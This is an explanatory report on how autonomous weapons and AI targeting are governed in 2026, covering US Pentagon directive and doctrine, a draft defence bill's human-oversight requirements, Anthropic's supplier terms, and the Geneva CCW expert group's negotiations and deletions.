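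The directive covers only weapons. A separate targeting aid such as Maven therefore seems to fall outside it, even if it proposes every target. A missile that flies to coordinates from Maven could count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, even if a person checked those coordinates only briefly.

### What changed in 2026?

The rules for choosing targets are in a separate doctrine. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and found a new chapter on the future of targeting. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that people start actions, and anticipates systems in which AI starts them while people monitor. It also says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

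The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever tools they use. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work, including war games, and pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm.

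The directive already allows AI to start attacks if the weapon passes review or is exempt. The doctrine still matters because it shows that the military expects to need such systems, and it could influence how staff plan and what equipment they request. Since the doctrine isn't public, outsiders can't check whether it gives more space to warnings or ambitions.

A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Some of the 2023 requirements may therefore be out of date.

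Congress is a separate source of rules. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so a later defence secretary couldn't simply drop it. It would also give more content to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to:

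- let human operators supervise them,
- include a way to intervene or end an attack,
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control,
- give controllers enough data to monitor what is happening,
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

A strict reading of these rules would exclude the valley drone, because nobody can supervise or stop it after launch. A looser reading might accept a timer as a way to end an attack, but a timer doesn't seem to count as manual control. The bill could therefore be much stricter than the directive, depending on how the Pentagon interprets a few words.

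The records could show investigators when a command had lowered a targeting aid's minimum score. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses can warn of trouble, and those reported with Patriot in 1991 might have served as such a warning.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to hold back these weapons in general. Its draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a separate bill's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, even though that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The testing requirement would achieve little if the office had too few testers. The draft is not yet law, since both chambers still have to agree on a text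 and the president has to sign it.

### A supplier's terms of use

A company can also restrict how a force uses its software, as the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed. Anthropic supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for use in the Iran war. Bloomberg reports that the dispute arose because Anthropic insisted that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for what the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. That answer didn't address the contract, but if it is accurate, Anthropic's condition would mostly have restricted future uses. A supplier's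 terms also bind only its own customers, so a force that dislikes them can buy from someone else. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, observes that the dispute gave momentum to start-ups that want to put AI into weapons.

Other terms restrict where a model runs. CIGI quotes a supplier that provides its models only through the cloud, so that they "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware". This should prevent a drone that has lost its link from using the model, but an officer at headquarters could still use it to rank targets.

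### What states agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a treaty or guidance.

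The group met formally for 30 days over three years, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. Some accounts give the date as 5 September; the chair had suggested that evening that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past midnight and still count as finishing on time. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the agreement a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions.

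#### Which weapons are covered?

The agreed description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system "is capable of" doing. In a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained that neither the designer's purpose nor the system's main function matters. So a drone sold to home in on a target chosen by its pilot would be covered if it could also search for another target by itself. Under the US directive, by contrast, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to attack only targets an operator has selected.

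The two definitions are almost the same in another respect. The chair said people have selected a specific group of targets if they have identified a particular formation. If they have only named a class and the system picks objects within it, the weapon is autonomous. The valley drone would be autonomous under both definitions.

#### The wording on control

The chair later summarised the report for a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed a requirement for "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and a specification of how people exercise that control and judgment. He did not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in his summary. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the title of one event held alongside the talks included the words "the Retreat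 from 'Meaningful'".

The order of the words may matter too. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In the chair's phrase, "human" modifies only "judgment". A government could therefore argue that fixed code supplies the control and an officer supplies the judgment before launch. Other governments could reply that only people can exercise control in the legal sense, and the phrase alone wouldn't settle this.

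#### Limits on targets, duration and area

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in a draft from December 2025, asked states to restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects of an attack. These limits closely resemble the mission constraints of the firing rule.

The final negotiations changed some of this language. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, the chair told delegates that one of the measures on control was now essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, with some clarification. In that report, the group said states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts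 2023 report*. That summary doesn't mention a cap on the number of attacks, which the December draft listed separately. Omitting the cap would be a loss because the cap does the most to stop a classifier from repeating a mistake.

In the last week of talks, Human Rights Watch asked delegates to keep two other measures in the draft. One was an assurance that only a person could change the system's targets and mission parameters. The December version was slightly weaker because it ruled out only significant changes made without human intervention, including changes through machine learning during the mission. In September the chair was using "material" to describe the changes that mattered, because he thought "substantially" was ambiguous. A rule limited to material changes could let a weapon shrink its permitted area as its navigation gets worse, but states would still have to agree on which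 changes are material.

The other measure was the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. In the December draft, states could meet this with timely deactivation, a self-destruct mechanism, or both. A drone without a radio link could comply if it destroyed itself after an hour, but this would not protect a crew that surrendered before then.

### What was taken out?

Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

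The words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" were all deleted. Their removal matters most for learned components. The chair had acknowledged that some delegations didn't regard these as agreed terms in the law of armed conflict and that states had no shared interpretation of them. The objection has some merit. A treaty that required "reliable" weapons would have to specify whether it meant the share of civilian vehicles that a classifier identifies correctly or the share of its flags that are correct. But states could have defined the word, and deleting it removed the requirement along with the ambiguity.

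The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) paired these four requirements with a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The requirements set out what states should build and test so that a commander could predict a weapon's effects. The chair's summary of the final report includes the more modest condition that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

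References to design and development were also removed. Designers decide what data a classifier learns from and whether a missing authorisation counts as a refusal, and a commander can't easily correct either choice before an attack. References to ethical considerations were removed as well, although under the December draft, states were to give them due regard.

Another change narrowed the text from international law in general to the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch had wanted to keep the broader wording because human rights law also applies. The difference matters most outside war. In law enforcement, the ICRC points out, human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile can't use less forceful means first.

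The chair removed a paragraph about making, acquiring and transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared "should" would weaken duties states already have. He left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but didn't block the text.

### What the ICRC wanted to add

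The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two new provisions in any treaty, neither of which would ban all autonomous weapons.

One ICRC proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people, whether a person's presence or touch triggers them or their target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also says police forces, armed groups or criminals might acquire these weapons. Rather than ban a sentry gun that selects human targets, the US directive requires senior officials to review it, and they could approve it.

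The other provision would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. An ordinary bus can become a military objective while it carries soldiers and become civilian again when they get off. A weapon launched while the soldiers are aboard might strike after they have left. A tank seldom changes status, so when an officer authorises an attack on tanks, they are more likely to still be military objectives when the weapon strikes.

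This restriction would also suit the limits of sensors, because a camera or radar may be able to identify a tank but not what a lorry is carrying. The drawback is that weapons could not select some lawful targets themselves. A person would have to select an ammunition lorry, for example, before a weapon could attack it. A version of this restriction appeared in earlier drafts but was gone by July.

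The two provisions would not protect the surrendering crew in the valley, because the drone's target profile is a tank, which is military by nature, and the men are only standing beside it. The ICRC's proposals would work best alongside limits on where and when such a weapon can be used, to keep it away from likely surrenders, or a requirement that a person look at the target.

### Why Russia, Turkey and the United States resist new limits

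Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions or bans. He said the weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

More accurate weapons could spare civilians, although the delegate gave no figures. His position that each state defines control for itself is harder to accept as a safeguard. One state might require a person to study each target for ten minutes, while another might count a 20-second glance or a box drawn on a map as enough. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The United States also leaves much to officials' judgment, but its published directive at least specifies who must approve a weapon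 and what they must check.

On the evening of adoption, Turkey's delegate put several conditions on record. She said the text creates no new legal obligations, and its references to control and human judgment neither set a standard beyond existing law nor require constant direct human control at every phase. She noted that Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that sets out the duty to verify targets, and she did not want states to treat the group's wording as settled customary law. She also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data, to protect Turkey's industry.

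She added that the measure on mission parameters doesn't prevent a weapon from acting by itself within limits a person has already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. This is close to Wood's position, but it doesn't include his requirement that users be competent. A government could add that requirement in its own policy.

The United States has long promoted its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", in the Geneva talks. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, traces the US position to two principles that the Geneva group adopted in 2019 with American help: the law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons, and people can't delegate responsibility for compliance to machines. US officials can point to the directive, the military's law-of-war manual and their legal reviews as putting both principles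 into practice. From that viewpoint, a new treaty could duplicate existing duties or restrict weapons that the US thinks it can use lawfully.

The existing rules arguably already prohibit many bad uses, probably including the launch on the bad morning. But they are vague about how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and whether someone must look at the target. A treaty could settle these details, but governments want freedom of action on them.

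### The mandate for 2028

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belonged to the convention, more than half of its parties but far from consensus. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed starting treaty negotiations. Anews reports that the parties instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

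Advocacy groups blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for resisting stronger language, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The mandate creates no new restrictions by itself. Because the convention works by consensus, a single party can stop the instrument from becoming a binding protocol in 2028. Turkey has said that the group's work should not be the basis for one.
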